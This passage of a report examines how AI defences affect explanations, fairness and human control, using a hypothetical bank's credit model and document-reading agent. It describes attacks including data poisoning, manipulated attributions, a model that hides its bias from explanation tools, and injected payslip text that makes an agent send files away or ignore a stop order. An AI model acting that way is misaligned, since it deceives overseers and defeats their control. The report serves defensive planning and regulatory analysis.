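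A class is a category that the model predicts, such as "cat" or "will repay", so a gap between classes doesn't necessarily mean a gap between groups of people. Suppose the credit model is right about 85 per cent of people who would repay and the same share of those who would default, and adversarial training changes these figures to 95 and 75 per cent respectively. Suppose also that 80 per cent of group A would repay, compared with 50 per cent of group B. Accuracy rises to 91 per cent for group A and stays at 85 per cent for group B, creating a six-point gap. The demographic parity gap remains at 21 points and the equal opportunity gap at zero, so whether the training has made the model less fair depends on which measure the bank uses.

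Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite more direct evidence from studies in which adversarial training increased disparities between demographic groups, especially when some kinds of example were rare in the training data. They also describe how adversarial training conflicts with training for fairness. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records so that small changes can't carry a record across it, whereas training for fairness tends to bring the boundary closer, which makes the model easier to fool.

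Researchers have spent several years trying to spread the benefit more evenly across classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews methods that give more weight to weaker classes, allow a different ε for each class, or focus on the worst-performing class. *GF-Score* lists further attempts from 2025 and 2026, and offers a way to measure the disparity in a finished model without attacking or retraining it. That would suit a bank that buys its model from someone else, but the method only compares classes, so the bank would still have to compare groups separately.

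There are good reasons to expect adversarial training to help protect explanations. It makes the model smoother, and Dombrowski and colleagues' bound implies that a gradient changes direction less over a short distance when the surface is flatter. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite work in which adversarial training also made gradients easier for people to interpret.

Their measurements are mixed. Attribution scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a blank one, and they measured how far the scores missed that total. After adversarial training, the average error rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on clothing and fell from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces. They count this as no conflict, although by their own rule a worse result on either data set should count as one. The measure also can't reveal manipulation, since the broker's attributions added up to 0.02 both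 before and after the attack.

Adversarial training may even help an attacker prepare attacks on explanations or fairness. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that it makes models easier to copy. In Waheed and colleagues' tests on census records, agreement between the copy and the original rose from about 95 to 98 per cent as the training became stronger. A closer copy gives the attacker more reliable gradients for designing these attacks.

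### Certified robustness

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee. Certified robustness does, and the most scalable version is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the answer c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is highest

Here η is bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. For a yes-or-no decision, if the model gives the same answer for a share p of all noisy copies, no change shorter than

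R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed decision. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 84 per cent of the copies agree, R is about equal to σ.

The guarantee covers only the decision, so it may not protect the explanation. Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom max(x₁, x₂) is at least 0.65. To turn the approval at (1.01, 1.00) into a refusal, an attacker would have to bring both inputs below 0.65, a move of at least 0.50. The decision is therefore safe against any shorter move. But moving to (1.00, 1.01), a distance of only 0.014, shifts the gradient explanation entirely from x₁ to x₂.

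Smoothing may still make explanations more stable in practice if the bank explains the smoothed model, because averaging over noise makes sharp bends in the model's function more gradual. To guarantee that stability, the bank would need one of the separate certificates for explanations.

Randomised smoothing also raises a problem for fairness. Vassilev and colleagues note that it typically certifies only some of a model's predictions. People close to the decision boundary miss out, and Nanda and colleagues found that groups can differ in how close they are, so the bank might be able to guarantee more decisions for one group than for another. A certificate also protects a biased refusal as firmly as a fair one.

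Formal verification, which proves properties of the network itself, has similar limits and works only on fairly small networks. The bank might be able to verify its credit model, but the language model behind its agent is far too large.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects confidentiality by making it hard to tell whether any one person's record was in the training data. Let D and D′ be data sets that differ by one record. For any set of possible results O, the training must satisfy

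P(result from D is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in O) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. This ε is unrelated to the limit in adversarial training. The usual method calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

Since no single record can have much influence, a few poisoned records can't either. Waheed and colleagues tested this with the same kind of backdoor in film reviews.

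| Poisoned reviews out of 67,349 | Attack success without differential privacy (%) | With ε = 8 (%) | With ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 67 | 99 | 4 | 2 |
| 673 | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97 | 99 |

The defence almost eliminated the attack when 67 reviews were poisoned but was useless when 3,367 were. It reduced accuracy by up to two points with ε = 8 and nearly eight with ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues relate the pattern to a theoretical bound, but the bound is much weaker than the result. With ε = 1, it allows 67 poisoned records to change the attacker's prospects by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, so it guarantees no meaningful protection. The protection at 67 reviews was observed in experiments with one model and one attack. Waheed and colleagues also cite other studies which found that private training can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning.

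These results give little reason to expect protection against fairness poisoning. The attacks by Van and colleagues and in *Adversarial Bias* added at least one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, far more than the 5 per cent at which differential privacy failed. The comparison is rough, because backdoor and fairness attacks work differently.

The mechanism that suppresses 67 poisoned reviews would also suppress the records of 67 genuine borrowers from a small community. Suppose the limit on each record's influence is 1. A typical borrower's record has an influence of 0.5 and passes unchanged, but an unusual borrower's record has an influence of 4, which is cut to 1. The model therefore learns less from the kinds of borrowers it has the least data on. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that differential privacy widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that the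 gap grows as ε shrinks. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan list methods that vary the limit to reduce the harm, along with theoretical work showing that no classifier can be private, fair and highly accurate at once.

Privacy and explanations can coexist, even though explanations release information and privacy requires withholding it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite a method that reuses earlier explanations for similar records, which keeps the explanations useful without using more of the privacy allowance. None of this makes explanations harder to manipulate. Private training tends to make a model less smooth, so if it affects the broker's attack at all, it may make the attack easier.

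### Why the defences interfere with one another

Filtering, adversarial training and differential privacy all tend to hurt people who are rare in the data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan suggest a common cause, conjecturing that defences affect unrelated risks by changing how much a model overfits (does better on its training data than on new data) and how much it memorises individual records. Models tend to memorise rare records because they can't learn them from a general pattern, so a defence that discourages memorising, or deletes the records, hurts rare people most.

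They also offer a rule for predicting side effects. For each defence and each risk, they list factors, such as model size or the number of rare records, and note whether the strength of the defence or the level of risk tends to rise or fall as each factor increases. If the defence and the risk both rise or both fall as a factor increases, the rule predicts that the defence will increase the risk. They say the rule agrees with their survey, with a few exceptions.

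The exceptions to the rule seem to matter for fairness. The number of rare records is the factor that affects both discrimination and all three defences. More rare records increase discrimination and make outlier removal more effective, so the rule correctly predicts that outlier removal increases discrimination. But they also make adversarial training and differential privacy less effective, so read literally, the rule predicts that those two defences reduce discrimination. The survey found that they increase it. The account of memorisation is still plausible, but a bank shouldn't use the rule to decide whether a defence is safe for fairness.

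Defences can also undo each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan identified two causes of conflict between pairs of defences. A later defence may overwrite the changes that an earlier one made, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one depends on. Watermarking can fail in the second way. A provider can watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor whose trigger only the provider knows, then use it to prove ownership if the model is stolen. In their tests on clothing pictures, further training to protect integrity by removing malicious backdoors also destroyed this protection against theft. The model's rate of correct responses to the watermark fell from 99.9 per cent to 10.2 per cent.

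They turned the two causes into a flowchart and compared its predictions with experimental results. The flowchart's balanced accuracy was 90 per cent on eight pairs of defences from earlier research and 86 per cent on 30 new pairs. A simpler rule, which assumes that defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages, scored 40 and 36 per cent. The flowchart still missed some serious conflicts. For example, when they pruned an adversarially trained model to remove backdoors, its accuracy on face images under attack fell from 37.4 per cent to zero, possibly because some of the weights they removed also helped the model resist attacks.

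A few of their combinations are directly relevant to explanations and fairness. Removing backdoors by further training or by pruning lowered the explanation error on both data sets. Pruning a model already trained for fairness narrowed its equalised odds gap from 10.9 to 2.7 points but lowered its accuracy by ten points. They didn't report how pruning alone affects fairness.

They also tested combinations of three defences and concluded that these can work. One combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the model's answers. Its explanation error on clothing pictures was 0.96, eight times that with explanations alone, although the error fell on faces. Two image data sets are weak evidence for a lender, but the increase is a good reason to measure explanations again after adding each defence.

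### Choosing a balance

Vassilev and colleagues write that it "may not be possible" to maximise every attribute of a trustworthy AI system at once, citing trade-offs such as those between explainability and robustness and between privacy and fairness. They also note that a system optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair, so leaving out defences has drawbacks too.

They recommend comparing systems on several attributes together. Suppose the bank has three versions of its credit model. The first has 90 per cent accuracy and a ten-point parity gap, the second has 88 per cent and a five-point gap, and the third has 87 per cent and an eight-point gap. The bank can reject the third, because the second is better on both counts. It cannot choose between the first two by calculation alone, because the choice depends on how much accuracy it would give up for fairness.

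The table gives the evidence for each defence. The entries for signing and access control are inferred from what each attacker needs, because none of the studies named there tested the defence. "Untested" means that the two surveys and Waheed and colleagues' library report no test of that effect, though a narrower study may have measured it.

| Defence | Explanations | Output fairness | Control |
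|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and access control | Helps against a replaced model (Noppel and colleagues); no effect on altered inputs (Pesce and colleagues) | Helps against an intruder who edits records (Van and colleagues); no effect on an invited participant (Kasyap and colleagues) | Helps limit the damage from a hijacked agent (Vassilev and colleagues); no effect on whether a document can hijack it (Dziemian and colleagues) |
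| Filtering training data | Untested | Harms small groups (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan); untested against fairness poisoning | Untested |
| Removing backdoors after training | Helps, by one measure of error (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan) | Helps when added to a fair model, at a cost of ten points of accuracy (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan) | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Harms on clothing, helps on faces (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan) | Harms (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan; *To be Robust or to be Fair* for classes) | Untested |
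| Certified robustness | Untested; the guarantee covers only predictions (Vassilev and colleagues) | Untested separately from adversarial training (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan) | Untested |
| Differential privacy | Untested; the aims conflict, though one adapted method combines the two (cited by Duddu, Zhang and Asokan) | Harms small groups (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan) | Untested |
| Separating instructions from documents | Untested | Untested for groups | Helps against requests hidden in CVs (Roy and colleagues) |

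## What should defenders protect first?

No single defence covers explanations, fairness and control, so the bank has to decide which protections to pay for first. The published advice differs, partly because it is meant for different readers.

### Rival advice on where to start

Kato and colleagues put integrity first. In their Map, a loss of integrity can damage all six other system properties, so they call keeping it intact "extremely difficult but essential". But not all of their countermeasures defend integrity. For controllability, they list only a "defensive method for integrity". For output fairness, they add three measures aimed at bias itself. For explainability, they list only explanation methods and "robust explainability", with no integrity defence. A bank that followed their table row by row would therefore protect its explanations separately.

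The OWASP AI Exchange advises people whose main job is security to get a solid grasp of security before learning about bias, performance and the use of AI. They can then use their instinct for what can go wrong to help the colleagues responsible for those areas. This is good career advice, but it doesn't help the bank decide whether to spend its next $20,000 on signing model files or on testing for bias. It also works only if the bank has such colleagues. If nobody at the bank is responsible for false attributions, nobody will deal with them while the security team focuses on security.

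Bezombes and colleagues, writing mainly for standards bodies and regulators, recommend handling cybersecurity and trustworthiness together. They argue that it would be inefficient, and even counterproductive, for security committees and AI committees to write rival standards for the same property, such as explainability. They want the committees to keep in regular contact so that standards on oversight or explainability take attackers into account. At the bank, this would mean that the people who measure approval rates tell the security team when a gap suddenly widens.

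The remaining option is to test explainability, fairness and controllability separately. The experiments support this because attackers changed explanations without changing predictions, widened gaps between groups while accuracy rose, and redirected agents without altering any files. But separate tests cost more, and someone has to set a pass mark for each.

A small bank can't do everything at once, and none of this advice accounts for who can reach its systems. A list of attacks that the bank's current checks would miss is more useful to it than a ranking of properties.

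### Finding the attacks that nobody would notice

The bank can draw up that list in four steps:

1. List everyone who can reach the system's inputs, training data, weights and prompts, including the documents that its agent reads.
2. For each of these people, write down what they could do to the predictions, the explanations, the approval rates of different groups and the agent's actions.
3. For each attack, name the existing check that would notice it.
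4. Where there is no such check, add one or remove the access.

The first step is easier to take one component at a time. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes between using a model that a supplier hosts, running a model that someone else built, and training or adapting one. Each leaves the customer with different responsibilities, and many products combine them. The bank runs a credit model that its provider trained. Suppose it also rents the language model behind its agent from a cloud company. It can check the credit model's file but has no access to the language model's.

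Suppose too that the provider accepts old loan records from brokers and small lenders through a web page, and adds them to its training data without comparing them with the original loan files. The bank's list might look like this:

| Who | Credit model's inputs | Credit model's training data | Weights and attribution code | Text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Their own form | Only by taking out a loan | None | Documents they submit |
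| Brokers | Many clients' forms, with results for each draft | Records they upload | None | Clients' documents |
| Provider's staff | None | All of it | Credit model | None |
| Bank staff | Can correct entries | The bank's own loan records | Can replace the installed copy | Standing instructions and internal files |
| Cloud company | None | None | Language model | Everything the agent sends to the model |

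Brokers can reach three of the four columns without breaking in. Suppose the bank has two checks: a signature on the credit model's file and a monthly accuracy measurement. The next table lists some of the attacks from earlier chapters and shows whether either check would detect them.

| Attack | Would the signature check notice? | Would the accuracy check notice? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
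| An intruder replaces the credit model's file | Yes | Perhaps | Nothing |
| An intruder replaces the attribution tool's reference data | Only if the signature covers that file | No | A wider signature |
| A broker adjusts a draft until its attribution looks harmless | No | No | A test of explanation stability |
| A lender uploads records chosen to make the model unfair | No | Perhaps not | Fairness tests by group, or a closed channel |
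| A payslip makes the agent send a file to a stranger | No | No | Limited permissions and human approval |
| A document makes the agent ignore an order to stop | No | No | A stop switch outside the agent, and regular tests of it |
| The provider's attributions hide the effect of postcode | No | No | A test that the provider doesn't control |

Signing the reference data is probably the cheapest improvement in the table, since the bank already has the software. It is also an integrity measure that protects explanations, which fits Kato and colleagues' advice. Defending against the five attacks below it in the table requires other measures.

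A "yes" in such a table is only a prediction until someone tries the attack. Staff could put a harmless instruction in a test payslip, or a batch of biased records in a copy of the training data, and see whether anyone raises an alarm. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* recommends testing human reviewers in the same way, with false urgency and with long runs of routine requests before a dangerous one.

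### What a check is worth

Once the bank has a list of missing checks, it can estimate how much each would save:

loss averted per year = yearly chance of the attack × loss if it succeeds × share of attacks caught

The figures below are invented. Signing the credit model protects against an intruder who replaces it, and the fairness tests protect against a lender who uploads biased records.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of attack (%) | Loss if it succeeds | Share caught (%) | Loss averted per year |
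|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $20,000 | 2 | $2 million | 90 | $36,000 |
| Fairness tests by group, with the upload page open | $20,000 | 5 | $2 million | 70 | $70,000 |
| Fairness tests by group, with the upload page closed | $20,000 | 0.5 | $2 million | 70 | $7,000 |

While the upload page is open, the fairness tests are a better purchase than signing, even though they catch a smaller share of attacks. If the provider closes the page, the chance of a poisoning attack falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The tests would then cost more than the losses they prevent, so signing should come first.

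Which property to protect first depends on who has access. Closing the page would also force a lender who could once poison the data with permission to break in. An attack that was direct under narrow integrity would then be indirect, and access controls might stop it. On these figures, closing the page by itself averts $90,000 a year. It is a better choice than the tests alone if it costs less than $40,000 a year, including the value of the honest records the provider would lose.

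The chance of an attack is the least certain figure, because nobody has good statistics on how often people poison credit models. The fairness tests cover their cost if that chance is above about 1.4 per cent a year, and they avert more than signing does if it is above about 2.6 per cent. If the bank's staff can't agree whether the chance is nearer 1 or 10 per cent, the calculation doesn't settle which measure should come first, and they might reasonably start with whichever they can have working sooner.

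The formula also assumes that catching an attack prevents the whole loss. That is realistic if the bank tests a new model before it goes live. If the bank tests only once a year, a biased model could refuse people for months before a test catches it. The $7,000 also covers only deliberate poisoning, but the same tests would reveal bias the model had picked up by accident. A bank that worries about both kinds of bias, or has a legal duty to look for them, has a reason to keep testing after the page closes.

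### Fairness tests after each retraining

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends validating a model after training, retraining or fine-tuning, before deployment, and periodically during operation where the remaining risk justifies it. Validation means running the model on a fixed set of test cases and looking for unexplained changes. The guide adds that tests for unwanted bias can reveal an attack, but it leaves the details of measuring bias to others.

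The bank's test set would be past applications with known outcomes. The bank should calculate the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and accuracy for each group, since an attack can change one of these without changing another. It should also store the test set away from the training data, so that someone who can poison the training data can't easily reach the test set.

A fairness check needs a large sample to detect small gaps in approval rates. With 500 people in each group and approval rates around 50 per cent, chance alone can move the measured gap by about six percentage points in either direction (a 95 per cent margin), so a real gap of five points could easily go unnoticed. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about two points.

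A small bank can learn more from the same data by running the old and new versions of the model on the same people. Suppose that, of 500 people in group B, the new version refuses 30 whom the old one approved and approves five whom the old one refused. Group B's approvals have fallen by 25, or five percentage points. Random changes would go in both directions about equally often, so a split of 30 to five is very unlikely to be chance. The bank would still have to find the cause, which might be an attack, a mistake or a real change in who repays.

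The bank should also keep one approved version as a permanent reference. An attacker who widened the gap by one point at each retraining might pass every comparison with the previous version, even though the gap would grow by eight points over eight retrainings.

If a test fails, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests responses such as returning to an earlier version, limiting the model to lower-risk uses, adding human review or switching the system off. It also warns that validation usually misses backdoors, so the 70 per cent in the invented example would be far too optimistic if the attacker used one.

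### Are the explanations stable, and are they true?

The guide describes explanations as a way to build users' trust and help security assessors, but it gives no test for detecting manipulated explanations. The bank would have to design its own test, which it could model on the broker's attack.

Staff could take several hundred recent applications and vary each in ways an applicant could defend, such as rounding the rent or using a card balance from a different day. They would keep the variations that move the estimate by less than 0.01 and record the largest change in any attribution score. The test should count the broker's draft as a failure, because its score for rental income falls below the level at which officers check documents.

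Testing with random variations will understate the danger, since a broker keeps the changes that help and builds on them. A better test would build on helpful changes in the same way, using as many drafts as a broker could plausibly submit. The bank can also limit the number of drafts, or ask an officer to look at any client whose application has been through dozens of them.

The bank could fix this weakness more simply by requiring a document check whenever the stated rental income exceeds a fixed amount, instead of relying on the attribution. A broker would then gain nothing by manipulating the score unless the client also declared less rent. It may often be easier to stop basing a decision on an explanation than to make the explanation robust.

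A dishonest provider's attributions could pass this test and still be false. To check, the bank could change only the postcode on a few hundred applications. If the estimates move by 0.08 on average while the attributions give postcode a score close to zero, something is wrong with the attributions. The altered applications need to look real, because a provider could otherwise detect them and hide the model's bias. Slack and colleagues' biased model did this by making unbiased predictions on the artificial inputs that an explanation tool generated.

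### Limits on what the agent may do

Fairness and explanation tests check for damage, but with an agent, defenders can often prevent it. The main measure, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls "least model privilege", is to give a model access only to the data and actions its task needs. In the Exchange's example, an AI system that summarises a user's email can read that user's messages but can't send any.

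The limits have to be in software outside the language model, because text in a payslip can override a rule that exists only in the agent's standing instructions. For example, the bank's mail server could accept the agent's messages only when they are addressed to the applicant whose file is open. Text in the payslip can't change that restriction.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. The guide suggests removing an agent's ability to write, send or read sensitive data while it processes untrusted material. The bank could disable its agent's email tool when the agent opens an applicant's document, and restore it only when the task ends or an officer clears it. The agent then couldn't ask an applicant for a missing payslip in the same task, so the bank might use a second agent that sends standard requests and never opens documents.

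A series of harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Sending one file to an outside accountant may be normal, but sending 200 to the same address isn't. The software should therefore keep a running total and refuse the next action when the total passes a limit.

The guide recommends human approval for actions that remain risky, with the level of oversight depending on the risk. An agent might act alone, act unless someone cancels, wait for approval, or be unable to start without a person. The levels matter because reviewers who see too many routine requests stop reading them, which the guide calls approval fatigue.

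Suppose the agent takes 600 actions a day, ten of which send a file outside the bank or change a customer's payment details. Approving all 600 at 15 seconds each would take two and a half hours, and few officers would still be paying attention at the end. Reviewing just those ten for two minutes each would take 20 minutes.

The approval also has to apply to exactly what the officer saw. The guide describes a single-use token that records who approved the action, its details and when the approval expires. If an officer approves sending a file to one address and the agent then tries another, the software rejects the attempt. The agent shouldn't write the request the officer reads, because a hijacked agent could make a theft look like an urgent favour to a customer.

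These measures still allow some harm, because permission rules cannot detect misleading summaries. Officers would have to check some summaries against the original documents.

Finally, the guide calls for a stop switch that works at any moment and that the agent can't control. Cutting off the agent's access to its tools would qualify, but sending it a message to stop would not. The bank should test the switch while the agent is handling outside documents, because those documents could make it ignore such a message.

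### Someone independent of the provider

Several of these tests are much less useful if the provider runs them. A provider that hid the effect of postcode is unlikely to report it, and even an honest provider may overlook weaknesses in its own design. The bank can run the postcode test itself or hire someone with no stake in the result. Either way, the provider shouldn't see the test cases in advance, because it could then tune the model to pass.

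An independent tester who can only submit applications and read the answers can measure approval gaps and the stability of attributions, but would probably miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. So the bank could ask for access to the weights and training records when it negotiates the contract, while the provider still has a reason to agree.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The bank may not be free to choose what to protect first. The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit assessment systems, according to National Law Review. Most of the duties below fall on the system's provider. The bank is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

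The Act's cybersecurity rule in Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who try to change its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its weaknesses. "Outputs" was added after the draft that Bezombes and colleagues quoted in 2023, which mentioned only "use or performance". An attack that changes an attribution but not the estimate does not obviously affect the system's use or performance, but it does alter an output if an attribution counts as one.

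The duties that concern explanations, fairness and control most directly are in other articles.

| Article | What it requires | Property it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Examining data sets for possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Output fairness |
| 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Explainability |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it | Controllability |
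| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Integrity, confidentiality and accuracy |

Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes Article 10, under which data sets are examined for biases likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The wording applies whether or not anyone planted the bias. But it concerns data, so examining only the data sets would not find bias that an intruder added by editing the finished weights.

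Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets a transparency standard without naming a technique (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Explanation methods can help meet it (aai-institute, *Transparency and Provision of Information*). However, an attribution that lists debts as the reason for a decision based on postcode would not help the bank interpret the output, regardless of who falsified it.

Article 14 is the most specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able, as appropriate, to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A recital, which explains the purpose of the rules, goes further. According to *Recital 73*, as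 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has constraints it can't override and responds to its human operator. An agent that ignored an order to stop would not meet that standard, even if every file it processed was correct.

Whether Article 15 covers a direct attack depends largely on the word "unauthorised". An applicant who hides an instruction in a payslip has permission to submit documents but not to direct the agent, so the rule probably applies. The broker is a harder case, because the bank invited brokers to try out drafts. The rule doesn't cover a provider that falsifies its own product's attributions, because the provider is not a third party, but Article 13 may. Questions like these arise from the gap between the Act's legal terms and those of machine-learning research, which Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to narrow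 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The article also lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The broker's draft doesn't fit that description well, because the prediction was correct. A provider could go through the whole list without testing whether anyone can manipulate the model's explanations.

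A July 2026 change to the Act separates these duties more clearly. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Meeting those conditions does not count towards Articles 10, 13 and 14, so a provider would have no legal basis for treating security compliance as proof of fairness, explainability or human control.

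The same regulation removes an obstacle to fairness testing. Lenders often hold no data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, partly because EU law restricts its use. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, and deployers such as the bank, process such data to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, if not before. The article does not require deployers to test. The organisation also may not share the data with other parties, so the bank might have to run the group comparisons itself and let an outside tester check only the method.

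### Dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties will apply to the bank's credit assessment from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant date, the European Union applies the rules to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs its credit model in 2027 might therefore have no duties under these articles until a major redesign, and it's unclear whether routine retraining would count as one.

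Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also reports that providers must still keep a system and a plan for monitoring their AI systems after sale, and that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template. The bank could ask its provider to include approval gaps and the stability of attributions in that plan.

The law is unlikely to provide the independent check. For stand-alone systems such as the credit model, the draft Act that Bezombes and colleagues described relied on the provider's own internal checks. The European Union's new list of system types for outside assessors doesn't cover the credit model, since biometric systems are the only stand-alone uses on it. If the bank wants someone other than the provider to test the credit model, it will probably have to arrange that itself.

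Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests, but they are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for moving the dates. Two of them, the European draft prEN 18282 and the international ISO/IEC 27090, deal directly with AI security. ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, was at the preparatory stage in 2023, according to Bezombes and colleagues. The OWASP AI Exchange, which has contributed 70 pages to each document, still labels the European one a draft in an overview that it updated in 2026, and describes its material as "feeding into" both.

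The bank should confirm the current stage of each document before it writes either into a contract. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard, one the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but following a draft gives no such assurance. A security standard also would not by itself show that the credit model treats groups fairly or that its attributions are true.
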